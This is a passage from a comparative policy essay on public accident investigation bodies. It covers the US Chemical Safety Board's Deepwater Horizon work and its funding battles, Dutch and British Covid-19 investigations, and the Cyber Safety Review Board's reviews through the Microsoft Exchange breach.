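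An even closer warning came on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, when the crew at Macondo itself was slow to respond to a kick. BP had an electronic system for reporting incidents but did not use it to look for underlying causes or to track corrections. Both companies measured and rewarded low rates of personal injury, which gave them little information about the risk of a blowout.

The board also found out why the crew had so little preparation for the crucial pressure test. BP's final written plan of 16 April did not mention the test. The crew received written instructions for it through another contractor on the afternoon of the accident.

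Much of this evidence came from legal proceedings brought by others. Lawyers suing over the spill had obtained company documents and sworn testimony, which the court began releasing in 2013. At a trial in 2016, rig workers who had earlier refused to answer questions to avoid incriminating themselves testified. The board could still revise its account, but the commission had disbanded years before. This benefit of permanence is separate from speed or experience.

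### Whether the later findings made a difference

The government was already reorganising when the commission published its advice. The Interior Department had renamed its drilling agency after the spill and begun to separate the officials who enforced safety rules from those who collected oil revenue. The commission's staff proposed going further, with a safety agency led by an engineer who was not a political appointee. They also proposed a safety institute run by the industry, like the one that nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. They did not want the American Petroleum Institute to run it, because it lobbies for oil companies. Other ideas included higher fees to pay for inspections and a gradual increase in the limit on companies' liability for spills, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel*.

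Some of the changes the commission recommended took place. The Interior Department created the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, and companies had to run a formal safety management program, which had been voluntary before the accident. But the reorganisation had begun before the commission reported, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board harshly criticized the results, mainly because the new rules required companies to carry out certain activities but not to reduce risk to any particular level. For example, a company had to manage the hazards it identified, but the rules did not specify how far it had to go. The board preferred the approach used in some other countries, where a company must show that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It also listed "an independent, qualified and adequately funded regulator"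 among the things that were missing or inadequate. The commission's staff had asked for much the same thing more than five years earlier.

The board released these findings the day before Interior announced its final rule on well control, according to the Oil & Gas Journal, so they came too late to influence it. The volume on the blowout preventer had been available to officials for almost two years, but in 2016 the board still believed that faults like those on the Deepwater Horizon could go unnoticed in equipment then in use. This was the board's own assessment of how others had responded to its work, and regulators might have judged the response more favorably.

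The government split up its offshore regulators after the disaster, but even that reform may not last. gCaptain, a maritime news site, has reported that the Trump administration is moving to reunite them.

### Why the board took six years

The board's leaders gave a reasonable defense in the 2016 report. The board started late, one company fought it in court for years, and others kept it out of some of the testing. Congress had asked for the investigation but declined to pay for it, so the board carried out its largest inquiry with its usual staff and budget. Its leaders called the ​case one of the most challenging the agency had faced.

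The board also had internal problems. In June 2014, the month it published its findings on the blowout preventer, a House committee held a hearing on its management. Bennear quotes a complaint from that hearing that the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, had driven away experienced investigators. If his critics were right, the departures would have hurt the board, because one this small cannot easily replace several senior investigators in the middle of its largest case.

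It is impossible to say how much of the delay each problem caused. The dispute with Transocean explains the slow start better than the slow finish, because the company began handing over evidence in 2013, three years before the last volumes came out.

The board also chose to investigate very broadly. Its staff met regulators, companies and workers' representatives from six countries, and studied company directors, shareholders and financial reporting as well as the rig. The House leaders had asked for some of this wider work, but the point about testing emergency systems did not depend on it. The board could have pressed that point separately and sooner, as the NTSB did when it issued urgent recommendations after the Potomac collision, long before its full report.

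### Six attempts to close the board

The board's recent record is better than Macondo suggests. The Seattle Times' *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026) reports that a chemical tank failure killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026, and that the board opened an investigation within a day. No one disputed that the board should investigate.

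The board also compares accidents, as supporters of permanent boards say they should. In a recent video, described in Processing Magazine's *CSB urges chemical plants to expand remote isolation equipment use*, the board examined three large fires from 2019 at plants in Texas and Pennsylvania. None of the plants had the right equipment for shutting off the flow of chemicals from a safe distance. Workers could not reach the valves, and the fires burned for days or weeks. The board had published a study of the problem in 2024 and was still asking for rules requiring the equipment.

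Over its history the board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations. WTOP News reports that companies, trade associations and state regulators adopted many of them. That doesn't show how long the changes took or how many accidents they prevented.

President Trump has tried to end the board's funding six times since 2017. He cannot abolish it himself because a law established it (Chemical Facility Security News, *CSB and the 119th Congress*, 2025). But Congress sets its budget every year and could stop its investigations by ending its funding.

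The administration argues that the board duplicates the work of regulators. It has also complained that the board recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce", according to *Chemical Safety Board Likely to Shut Down*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The board does lack that authority, but this is a weak argument for closing it. The NTSB lacks it too, and Congress separated investigators from regulators on purpose. The claim of duplication is stronger. The board's work on Macondo did overlap with several other inquiries, but its findings on the wiring and the bent pipe show that it was not simply repeating them.

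In 2025 the White House proposed closing the board by October of that year, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. The board's own budget request was for zero dollars, The Spokesman-Review reported. Congress refused, and in January 2026 large majorities in both chambers approved $14 million for the board, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026).

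The president then again proposed no funding for fiscal year 2027. A House subcommittee offered about $8.2 million, a cut of more than 41 per cent. On 3 June, eight days after the Longview disaster, the full House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment restoring the budget to $14 million. The amendment came from Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026).

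Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November. A temporary law funded federal agencies until 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version of the relevant bill on 12 November, leaving the two chambers about a month to agree on a budget or extend the temporary law.

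The board has survived every attempt so far, but the repeated threats have harmed it. Its budget has been flat since 2023 while prices have risen, and a former member, Catherine Sandoval, told The Seattle Times that a cut of about 40 per cent would have left too little to support its current staff. The timing of the June vote also suggests that a permanent board may depend on public attention after a disaster, much as a commission does.

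### Which problems were avoidable

In November 2014, five months after the House hearing, AIChE/CCPS published guidance for countries that want to set up a similar board. Several of its suggestions are directly relevant to what went wrong at Macondo.

They advised legislators to define clearly what a new board may investigate, and suggested possibly excluding highly specialised sectors such as offshore oil exploration. A clearer law could have prevented the board's long fight with Transocean. But if Congress had excluded offshore drilling, the board would not have produced its analysis of the blowout preventer. Congress would have done better to include the sector explicitly and fund the board for an unusually large case.

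The engineers also recommended that boards sign agreements with other agencies on site access and evidence sharing before any accident. Such an agreement might have given the board a larger part in the equipment tests, but it would not have bound Transocean, a private company, to cooperate.

They wanted the board to have at least five members, and an odd number to avoid tied votes. The chair would run the agency day to day, while the full board approved the budget, chose which accidents to investigate and hired the most senior staff. Members would assess their own performance every year, and the law would protect staff who reported neglect or misconduct by their leaders. These rules could have exposed the conflict at the Chemical Safety Board earlier, although the Gander investigation shows that formal rules can't make board members trust each other.

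For very rare disasters, the guidance describes a British arrangement that resembles NASA's plan for the Columbia board. After a major industrial accident, the safety authorities can set up a Major Incident Investigation Board with an independent chair. This arrangement might suit deepwater drilling, where a small permanent board would struggle to keep enough specialists between blowouts. A board set up this way would still need legal powers granted before an accident, and someone to follow up on its advice.

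The guidance also recommends staggering members' terms so that a board never loses all its leaders at once. Safety+Health reported that the terms of the Chemical Safety Board's current members end in February 2027, so the board could soon have a budget but no members to approve its reports.

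## Covid-19 in the Netherlands and Britain

The Macondo investigators mainly studied three companies, while those investigating Covid-19 had to judge how whole governments handled a crisis that lasted more than two years. In the Netherlands, much of this work went to the Dutch Safety Board, a permanent body that covers many kinds of accident. Britain held a statutory public inquiry. The Dutch board published its first report almost two and a half years before the British inquiry did, but its chairman soon complained that ministers had done almost nothing with it. The British inquiry made ministers answer questions in public.

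### A board for almost any accident

The Dutch parliament passed the board's founding law in December 2004. The law, *Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (Staatsblad, 2004), dissolved an older board that covered only transport and moved its staff to the new one. The new board may investigate almost any event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. It may also examine how the authorities dealt with the consequences, the power that matters most in a pandemic. The law excludes riots, police action to keep order, and combat.

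The board must investigate certain accidents in aviation, shipping, industry and rail, and these make up most of its work. Outside those fields it chooses its own cases. According to *The Dutch Safety Board*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the board first considers how strong the public interest is, whether there are new lessons to learn, whether investigators suspect a wider safety problem in the sector, and whether another organisation could do the research instead.

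Ministers, mayors and citizens can ask the board to investigate. If a minister asks in writing, the board has four weeks to decide under the 2004 law. It can extend that deadline once, and it must give reasons if it refuses. A minister can forbid an investigation only for overriding reasons of national security or international order.

Dutch investigators may enter any building except a private home, demand information and copy documents. Anyone who refuses to cooperate risks up to three months in prison or a fine of up to €4,100. The fine is too small to deter a company like Transocean, which fought the US Chemical Safety Board for years, but the threat of prison might deter its managers.

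In return, witnesses get strong protection. Courts and disciplinary bodies can't use a witness's statement to the board as evidence unless the witness agrees. Investigators can't be called to testify about a case, and with few exceptions they don't report crimes they discover. The Dutch Safety Board's brochure *For Safety* (2023) explains that the board gives police and prosecutors only limited information, and only in cases of murder, manslaughter, hostage-taking or terrorism. Under the 2004 law, that exception covers recordings, such as those from a cockpit, but not witness statements. The aim is to let people speak openly without harming themselves or their families, according to the board's *Increasing safety through investigation* (2023).

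The Institute for Government describes the board's investigations as private, but this is partly the board's choice, because the law also allows it to hold sessions at which witnesses testify under oath. These sessions are public by default, although a witness who fears prosecution or a lawsuit can insist on testifying in private.

Before publishing a report, the board sends a draft to the people and organisations whose actions contributed to the event. They have four weeks to comment, and the board must explain in the report why it rejected any important objection. Air New Zealand's managers had no such chance to answer Mahon's finding of a conspiracy. The board's reports must not name the individuals involved.

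The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. The original law gave public bodies six months to state their position, with two possible extensions of three months. It also required a minister to report to parliament every year on what had happened to the board's advice. The board can also investigate the follow-up to its recommendations, and it published 23 follow-up reports in 2023.

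Parliament also required a review of the board after three years and then every five, whereas Canada's lawmakers required only one review of theirs. A government memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid in verband met enkele aanpassingen* (2018), summarises the evaluation completed in January 2014. The evaluators thought the board was working well but wanted its investigations to be more transparent. They found it plausible that its work improved safety, which is probably as much as anyone could show.

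### Three reports on one pandemic

The board began its Covid investigation on 7 May 2020, according to the Institute for Government, after a request from the cabinet. The government was asking for an investigation of its own conduct in the first months of the crisis, whereas the usual worry about commissions is that governments will delay them. The board could start at once because it already had staff and powers. As the pandemic continued, it decided to publish its findings in parts.

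| Part | Subject | Began | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government's preparations and first response, up to September 2020 | 7 May 2020 | 16 February 2022 |
| 2 | Vaccination, masks, school closures and the curfew, September 2020 to July 2021 | 20 April 2021 | 12 October 2022 |
| 3 | How the government managed risks to public health, January 2020 to September 2022 | 8 March 2022 | 25 October 2023 |

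Even with permanent staff, the board took between 18 and 21 months to complete each of the three parts, longer than the twelve-month target that the law sets for a report on a single accident. The board did not break the rule, because a pandemic is not a single accident.

In the first part, the board concluded that the Netherlands was badly prepared for a long national health crisis. Care homes had suffered most, with about half of the country's Covid deaths up to September 2020. The board called this a "silent disaster", according to Click2Houston's *Dutch probe criticizes government's pandemic response* (2022). It blamed how the country had organised its health sector and crisis response. For example, the government and its panel of medical experts, the Outbreak Management Team, had never clearly divided their roles, and neither had the ministries involved.

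The second part came out more than a year after the period it covered. The Dutch Safety Board's *Approach to COVID-19 crisis* acknowledged that the authorities had already changed parts of their approach. It recommended that the public health institute, RIVM, write rules of procedure for the Outbreak Management Team. RIVM was already drafting them, according to its *Initial response to Safety Board report on COVID-19 crisis*. Anyone who later counts this recommendation as a success will have to allow for that earlier start. The same applies to the American offshore regulator, which had begun to reorganise before Obama's commission reported.

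The third part covered the whole crisis and made the broadest criticism. The cabinet kept the same basic priorities, and the health minister kept leading the decision-making, even after an emergency in hospitals had become a crisis for society. Dutch News' *Safety board criticises inflexible Dutch response to coronavirus* (2023) gives the effect of school closures on young people as an example of what this approach neglected.

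These findings concern ministries and cabinet decisions, a level that the Scandinavian railway boards hardly ever reached. The Dutch board's mandate helps explain the difference. Its members also had varied backgrounds. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the chairman when the first part came out, had been finance minister in an earlier cabinet under the same prime minister, Mark Rutte. His comments after that part came out suggest that his past did not make him too gentle with the government.

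### What the Dutch government did with the advice

The first report came out a day after the health minister, Ernst Kuipers, announced that almost all restrictions would end within weeks. Its ten recommendations came early enough to help with a new wave of infections, but just as the pressure to act was falling.

The government replied six weeks later and accepted the conclusions. The Dutch Safety Board waited for a longer-term plan before it judged the response, and then expressed concern in *Netherlands’ crisis response not yet structurally improved*. Dijsselbloem thought the sense of urgency had faded.

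He was blunter in a newspaper interview, which NL Times reported on 1 July in *Cabinet ignoring Safety Board's Covid-advice, chairman says* (2022). He said the cabinet had done almost nothing with the advice. It still had no detailed scenarios for future waves, and the health minister still couldn't give orders to hospitals or regional health services in a crisis. Kuipers answered that he preferred to work through agreements with each sector, and that the board was wrong to suggest the cabinet didn't want to act.

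Dijsselbloem was judging the response to his own board's work less than five months after publication. Giving a minister power over hospitals takes longer than that, and Kuipers was entitled to disagree about whether it is wise, which is a political question. But in October 2023 the Dutch Safety Board's *Recommendations Approach to COVID-19 crisis Part 3* repeated some of the earlier advice because the same problems still needed work. According to an NL Times headline, the board later objected when a new government cut the budget for pandemic preparedness.

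The Netherlands had an early diagnosis, a government that agreed with it, and a permanent body to keep asking what had changed. By the board's account, the main reforms were still not adopted. Like the NTSB with its advice on ADS-B In, the board could keep raising the issue but had no power to make the decision.

### How the British inquiry worked

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced in May 2021 that Britain would hold an inquiry, but not until the following spring. He argued that starting sooner would burden officials who were still fighting the virus. The Dutch cabinet had asked for an investigation a year earlier, despite facing the same problem.

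*Public inquiries* (Williams, 2026), a paper for the Nuffield Foundation, explains how such an inquiry works. The minister who sets it up also appoints the chair, who then has wide freedom over how to run it. Hearings should be public unless there is good reason to restrict them, and a statutory inquiry can compel witnesses to testify. It can't decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime or liable for damages.

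Johnson therefore appointed the person who would judge his decisions, Heather Hallett, a retired Court of Appeal judge. Her inquiry formally began in June 2022. She divided it into ten modules, on subjects such as preparedness, political decisions, hospitals, vaccines and care homes, each with its own evidence and hearings. Governments, health bodies and groups of bereaved families could become "core participants", whose lawyers saw documents in advance, made statements and, with Hallett's permission, questioned witnesses.

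Her inquiry was also able to resist the government that had created it. The Cabinet Office refused to hand over some of Johnson's messages and notebooks without removing material it considered irrelevant. Hallett insisted on deciding for herself what was relevant, and in July 2023 the High Court ruled in her favor. The Dutch board can also demand documents, but the 2004 law lets certain ministers mark what they provide as confidential, which prevents the board from publishing it.

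Hallett published her first report in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an outbreak of influenza. The second, in November 2025, dealt with political decisions and concluded that the United Kingdom's four governments had done "too little, too late". More reports were due. By late 2025 the inquiry had cost nearly £200 million.

### Most of the delay came before the start

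The Dutch board finished its whole series almost nine months before Hallett's first report appeared. Most of that gap was not due to investigators working in private being faster than judges holding public hearings.

The Dutch board took 21 months to produce its first report, and Hallett took about 25 from the formal start of her inquiry. Her first report came out 29 months after the board's, but she had started almost 26 months later. If Johnson had set up the inquiry in May 2020 and it had worked at the same pace, its first report would have appeared within a few months of the Dutch one.

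The comparison is rough because Hallett's first report covered only preparedness, while the Dutch one also covered the first months of the response. Her report on political decisions came almost three and a half years after the inquiry started, and the later modules had to wait for hearings. The Dutch board finished the whole task faster. But the first usable advice came late in Britain mainly because ministers could choose when to start the inquiry, a choice they would not have with a permanent board that can open its own cases.

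Hallett made her first recommendations more than a year after the World Health Organization declared the emergency over, so they could only help with the next pandemic. The government replied in January 2025, and that autumn it ran a national pandemic exercise, which Hallett had recommended. This doesn't show that Britain took its inquiry more seriously than the Netherlands took its board, because an exercise is easier to arrange than a change in who controls the hospitals.

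### What families gain from public testimony

In July 2022 Dijsselbloem also complained that Rutte had not signed the cabinet's reply to the report, even though Rutte had chaired the most important meetings and been the public face of the response. Dijsselbloem found this strange when it came to "accountability, looking back, and drawing lessons for the future". He was asking the prime minister to answer for his decisions, but the board he chaired may not assign guilt, and he could only take his complaint to a newspaper.

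Many people who lost relatives want that answer as a large part of an investigation. A daughter can learn from a safety report that the crisis structure failed to protect care homes, but not which minister decided to discharge untested patients into her father's home, or what he knew at the time. At a public hearing she can watch him explain the decision under oath, and her lawyer may be able to challenge him. The inquiry also publishes the documents and transcripts, so she can judge his explanation for herself.

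Williams quotes Ian Kennedy, who chaired a British inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol, as saying that part of an inquiry's purpose is to have those in authority account for themselves on a public stage, where people can also express anger and distress. Kennedy wanted those affected to feel that someone had heard their concerns, so that life could move on.

Involving families also helps an inquiry learn. The lawyers at the Erebus inquiry uncovered facts about the airline's management that the permanent investigator had underplayed, and families' lawyers have good reason to look for similar facts. Families' questions helped shape the evidence in the British inquiry, unlike in the American party system.

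The disadvantages are also serious. Williams, who supports inquiries, compares some of the live-streamed questioning of politicians to "ancient rituals of public justice" and thinks it comes close to a show trial. An official who expects this will prepare with a lawyer and admit as little as possible. Victims often find the process too legalistic and feel shut out. Public blame rarely leads to punishment. No one was prosecuted after the 2011 inquiry into the death of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi man, in British army custody, although the inquiry found evidence of criminal conduct.

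Families can sometimes learn the truth without a courtroom. The Hillsborough Independent Panel examined the 1989 stadium disaster, which killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. It had no power to compel witnesses and worked mainly from documents. Williams reports that it was widely considered a success because it uncovered facts that the authorities had suppressed for years and treated the bereaved with respect. Families may therefore value disclosure of the documents as much as cross-examination. The Dutch board offers neither, since the law keeps its evidence secret.

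The Dutch parliament has since opened its own inquiry into the pandemic, which it expects to take three years. According to the Institute for Government, the inquiry is looking at decision-making in government and at the role of the House of Representatives. These subjects suggest that the board's three safety reports were not enough because members of parliament also wanted to hold ministers to account, which the board is legally barred from doing, and to examine their own part in supervising them. The cost of the Dutch approach should therefore include the second inquiry. Although the board worked quickly, the country still had a long wait for political answers.

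Running the two separately still has advantages. The board could talk to officials in confidence during the crisis and publish practical advice, and politicians could argue about responsibility later. But the later inquiry can't use the board's confidential interviews, so its staff have to question many of the same people again, several years after the events.

### Should Britain copy the Dutch board?

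The Institute for Government thinks Britain could learn from the Dutch model "for some topics, at least". It likes the board's quick start, its continuing oversight of recommendations and its non-adversarial methods, which it contrasts with the legal battles at British inquiries. But it proposes such a board only as an option alongside full statutory inquiries. This is sensible, because a board suits events where the main question is how to prevent the next one. It is much less suited to an event like the infected blood scandal, in which thousands of people died or fell seriously ill after treatment with contaminated blood products, and survivors had spent decades trying to find out what officials had hidden.

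Britain already has permanent boards for particular sectors. The public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, which killed 31 people, recommended an independent investigator, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch began work in 2005. A one-off inquiry thus led to a permanent board, much as the crisis over Gander and Dryden did in Canada. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body became a statutory body in October 2023, with legal protection for what staff tell its investigators. Less than two years later, a review by Penny Dash recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes, and ministers accepted. The transfer, which requires legislation, would put the investigators inside a regulator, the kind of tie that the US Congress ended for the NTSB in 1974.

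### Proposals to reform inquiries

Most of the British debate is about how to improve inquiries. In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the country was failing to learn from them because nobody checked whether governments had carried out their recommendations. It proposed that a committee of both Houses of Parliament do the checking. In its response the following year, the government praised inquiries as an "independent, legitimate and trusted" way to investigate complex matters of public concern. Williams writes that parliamentary committees, charities and think tanks have all reviewed the system, but none has persuaded the government to coordinate a reform.

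He has good evidence that the lessons don't last. Over the past 25 years, inquiry after inquiry into the National Health Service has found the same institutional cultures, which protected medical professionals and showed patients too little care and respect.

Williams also objects to the minister's control over appointments. The Infected Blood Inquiry pointed out that the person who decides whether to hold an inquiry may want to defend their own department. Sulitzeanu-Kenan measured the same problem in British appointments before the 2005 Act. Williams would let Parliament, advised by a permanent Council of Inquiries, order an inquiry when the government refuses. The council would apply published criteria, such as systemic failure, harm caused by a public body and high public concern. It would then monitor the government's response and report to Parliament.

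His council would leave investigations to one-off inquiries, each of which could still have its own members and methods. It would give them two advantages of a permanent board: a decision to investigate that does not depend on one minister, and someone to follow up afterwards. He also wants inquiries to use more methods from social science and fewer from the courtroom, except where human rights law requires a formal investigation. The Dutch experience suggests that follow-up may not be enough. The Netherlands already has deadlines for replies, annual reports to parliament and a permanent body that complains, yet the board still found little progress on its most important advice.

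### Evidence in favor of inquiries

Much of the poor reputation of British inquiries rests on anecdotes and studies of single cases. Interviews with 100 people involved in or affected by four inquiries give a better impression. The inquiries followed the 2003 SARS outbreak in Ontario, the 2007 floods in England, the 2009 bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria and the 2010 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Each place later faced a similar emergency that tested the reforms. The interviewees included inquiry staff, ministers, officials who had to carry out the recommendations, emergency workers and independent experts.

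They credited all four inquiries with changes that helped. After the English floods, the government followed a recommendation to bring its weather forecasters and river experts together in a Flood Forecasting Centre. One official recalled that during the winter storms of 2013–14, the center warned of a dangerous storm before it had formed. Victoria improved its warnings to the public, and when a fire destroyed 116 houses around Wye River in 2015, everyone got out alive. In New Zealand, inspectors used new procedures to check buildings in Wellington after the earthquake of November 2016. Ontario's health officials could track infections by computer in the 2009 influenza pandemic, whereas during SARS they had used sticky notes on a wall.

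The inquiries also helped agencies work together, often by putting one official or organisation in charge. Several deliberately made their advice hard to refuse. The flood review, for example, worked out what its recommendations would cost and supplied a plan for carrying them out. Its secretary said that otherwise "you let people off the hook".

Interviews are a weak measure of success, because many of the people interviewed had written the recommendations or carried them out, and had reason to think the effort worthwhile. The later emergencies also differed from the original ones. If a later fire killed nobody, people may simply have had more time to leave. The interviews took place before Covid-19, which was a much harder test of Ontario's reforms than the 2009 influenza. Still, outside experts often agreed with the officials, and most of the harsher claims about inquiries rest on less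 evidence.

Caution made the recommendations easy to adopt but also limited them. Almost all the changes improved existing systems, and very few altered those systems' goals. The main exceptions were Victoria's decision to put saving lives first in a bushfire and Ontario's acceptance that officials should take precautions before the science is certain. The Dutch board also drew lessons of this more demanding kind when it criticised the cabinet for never reconsidering its priorities and advised giving a minister power over hospitals.

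The four inquiries also used very different methods. Public managers ran the English flood review as policy research, and Ontario's SARS Commission modeled itself on an accident investigation board. Only the New Zealand commission relied mainly on judicial hearings. The results are therefore good evidence that a temporary body can produce lasting improvements, but weaker evidence for the long, lawyer-led kind of inquiry that Britain chose for Covid-19.

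## The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board to study serious failures of computer security. The board could only ask for evidence, whereas the Dutch and British investigators of Covid-19 could legally demand it. Its designers modeled it on the NTSB but left out most of the features that make the NTSB independent. The board completed three reviews between 2022 and 2024, the last of which severely criticized Microsoft. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members before they could finish a fourth.

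### The case for a transport board for software

The Belfer Center's *Workshop Organization and Format* traces the idea behind the board to 1991, when the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a central record of computer break-ins. Engineers and lawyers repeated the proposal for thirty years with little result. Interest revived in December 2020, after the discovery that a Russian espionage campaign had reached federal agencies through tampered updates to software from the company SolarWinds.

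In the spring of 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center brought together more than 70 experts online to work out what a "Cyber NTSB" might look like. They agreed that the security industry already shared plenty of raw data, such as samples of malicious software. But it lacked an account of why attacks succeeded, because after most incidents nobody tries to find out. A company that discovers a break-in usually wants the attackers out as cheaply as possible, and if it expects lawsuits, it may prefer not to learn too much. Regulators sometimes investigated further but rarely shared the results. People had hoped for two decades that insurers would investigate the causes, but they had not.

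Some senior participants rejected this premise, saying the industry already knew what caused major incidents. Another participant asked why, in that case, it had so many different security standards. One participant shared a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five incidents. Another, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of the five, said the paper was wrong and the true facts were not public. If so, even careful researchers could not learn that incident's cause from the public record, which is a good argument for an official investigator.

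The organisers' report, the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, follows aviation in calling for independent investigations that keep fact-finding separate from fault-finding. It also calls for a system to study near misses, which are easier to examine because at least one defence worked. The organisers doubted that companies would cooperate fully with a board that lacked subpoena power. They thought the government's planned board might learn something about SolarWinds because the case was so prominent, but that other reviews would be nearly impossible without that power. Both predictions turned out to be wrong.

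### What the order copied and what it left out

President Biden ordered the board's creation on 12 May 2021, as the workshop was winding up. Like the NTSB, it would study what went wrong and make recommendations, with no power to punish companies or write rules. The table compares the two in other respects. It draws on the order's text in the Federal Register (2021), DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) and DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

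| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Presidential order, with renewal every two years |
| Members | Five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Up to 20, part-time, from government and industry |
| Staff | More than 400 | A few full-time employees |
| Home | Outside every department | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Choice of cases | The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents | Senior officials convene it; the selection criteria are private |
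| Evidence | Subpoenas | Voluntary cooperation |
| Replies to recommendations | The transport department must answer within 90 days | No duty to answer |

The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) appointed the members. CISA is the part of the department that helps defend federal and other important networks. The government members included officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA. Others came from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks, a security firm.

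Part-time membership could attract senior engineers who would never leave their jobs to join a government board but might serve on one for a few months. These members understood the current technology better than most full-time officials could, and they did more of the investigating themselves than NTSB members do. But they still worked for companies that might be rivals, customers or suppliers of the company under review.

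In practice, the board was a series of commissions under one name. It had a charter, a pool of members and a small staff, so it did not start from nothing each time. But officials had to convene it for each case, and it had no formal system for tracking past recommendations. It most resembled the pre-arranged Columbia board, except that the government used the cyber board more than once. In the cyber board's *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), its members asked for the powers and resources to make the board "built to last".

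### The SolarWinds review that never happened

Biden's order required the board to start with SolarWinds and make recommendations within 90 days of its establishment, but the board never reviewed the case. Rob Silvers, the Homeland Security official who chaired the board, said the White House and his department had decided that reviewing a newer problem, Log4j, was a better use of the board's time.

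DFRLab reports two other explanations from commentators. A review might have exposed how poor the government's own security was, or the board might have been unable to investigate such a prominent attack without subpoenas. Nobody has shown that either is true. But by Silvers's own account, executive branch officials dropped a review whose subjects included federal agencies. They could not have done this so easily if an act of Congress had required the review.

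The SolarWinds attackers had abused Microsoft's systems for checking who a user is, and in 2023 a different group of hackers exploited related technology to read government email. If the Board had investigated SolarWinds, it might have drawn attention to the weakness earlier, although no one can know whether Microsoft would have fixed it in time.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

Log4j is free software that programmers build into other programs to record what those programs do. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take control of many of the computers running it. The board worked on the case from February to July 2022. It gathered information from about 80 organisations and individuals, according to ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j*, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before its disclosure. It also warned that the flaw was "endemic",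 so organisations would be dealing with it for years, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS review board declares Log4j an 'endemic vulnerability'* (2022).

Five months was quick, and many security commentators praised the report. But it made broad recommendations, such as managing vulnerabilities better and investing more in secure software, and it is hard to tell what they changed. In 2023, for example, federal agencies proposed that contractors keep lists of the components in their software. This largely matched the board's advice, but the agencies cited Biden's 2021 order as their main source.

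The next review, which took about eight months and ended in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into large companies mostly by tricking people. One common trick is to persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to the criminal's phone, which then receives the victim's login codes. The board recommended login methods that are harder to defeat and better security at phone companies. A few months later, the Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules on moving phone numbers, and its chairwoman credited the board's recommendation. This is the clearest evidence that any of the board's reports led to a binding rule.

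However, many people in the industry thought Lapsus$ was a poor choice, because security companies had already studied the group and another government task force was responsible for such crimes. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the 2021 order and later joined the board, agrees in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025). He thinks the board should review specific incidents where it can learn something others can't, and that Log4j narrowly met this standard but Lapsus$ didn't.

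### Microsoft and the forged passes

The third case was a much better fit. In the summer of 2023 hackers linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital pass called a token, signed with a secret key to show that it is genuine. The hackers used tokens signed with one of Microsoft's own keys. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Greene writes that the hackers could have opened almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

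Homeland Security announced the review in August 2023 and published the report on 2 April 2024. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and identified an organisational cause, the inadequate security culture at Microsoft, one of the world's most valuable companies, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024).

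The choice of case helped the board be so direct. Thousands of organisations used Log4j, and Lapsus$ had many victims, so advice on either had to suit almost everyone. In this case, Microsoft alone had built and run the system that failed. The board also reported serious errors by Microsoft that had not been public before.

The board got this evidence because Microsoft chose to cooperate and let members question the people involved. Microsoft's reasons are not on record, but it had a good deal to lose by refusing, since it sells to the federal government and the victims included a member of the cabinet. A company with fewer government customers, or with more to hide, might have refused. The Harvard workshop was therefore too pessimistic about what a board without subpoena power could achieve, but one company's cooperation is weak evidence that others would cooperate. Transocean fought the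 Chemical Safety Board for years even though that board could issue subpoenas.

Investigating Microsoft also tested the board's conflict-of-interest rules, because several members worked for the company's competitors. Members withdrew from a case for the first time. Homeland Security's ethics lawyers reviewed members' finances and interests for each investigation, but the department did not publish the standard they applied. Greene proposes letting the board appoint temporary voting members when withdrawals leave it short of expertise.

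After the report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all employees in a memo that when security conflicted with another priority, they should choose security. Greene regards this as a major achievement for such a young board, but he was a senior adviser on that review, and the intrusion itself had already greatly embarrassed Microsoft. The memo was also only a promise. Someone needed to check a year or two later what had changed, and by then the board had no members.

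### Objections in the Senate

Most of the public criticism of the board came before the Microsoft report. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024) is the transcript of a hearing on 17 January 2024, when the board had finished only its first two reviews. None of the three witnesses was a member of the board.

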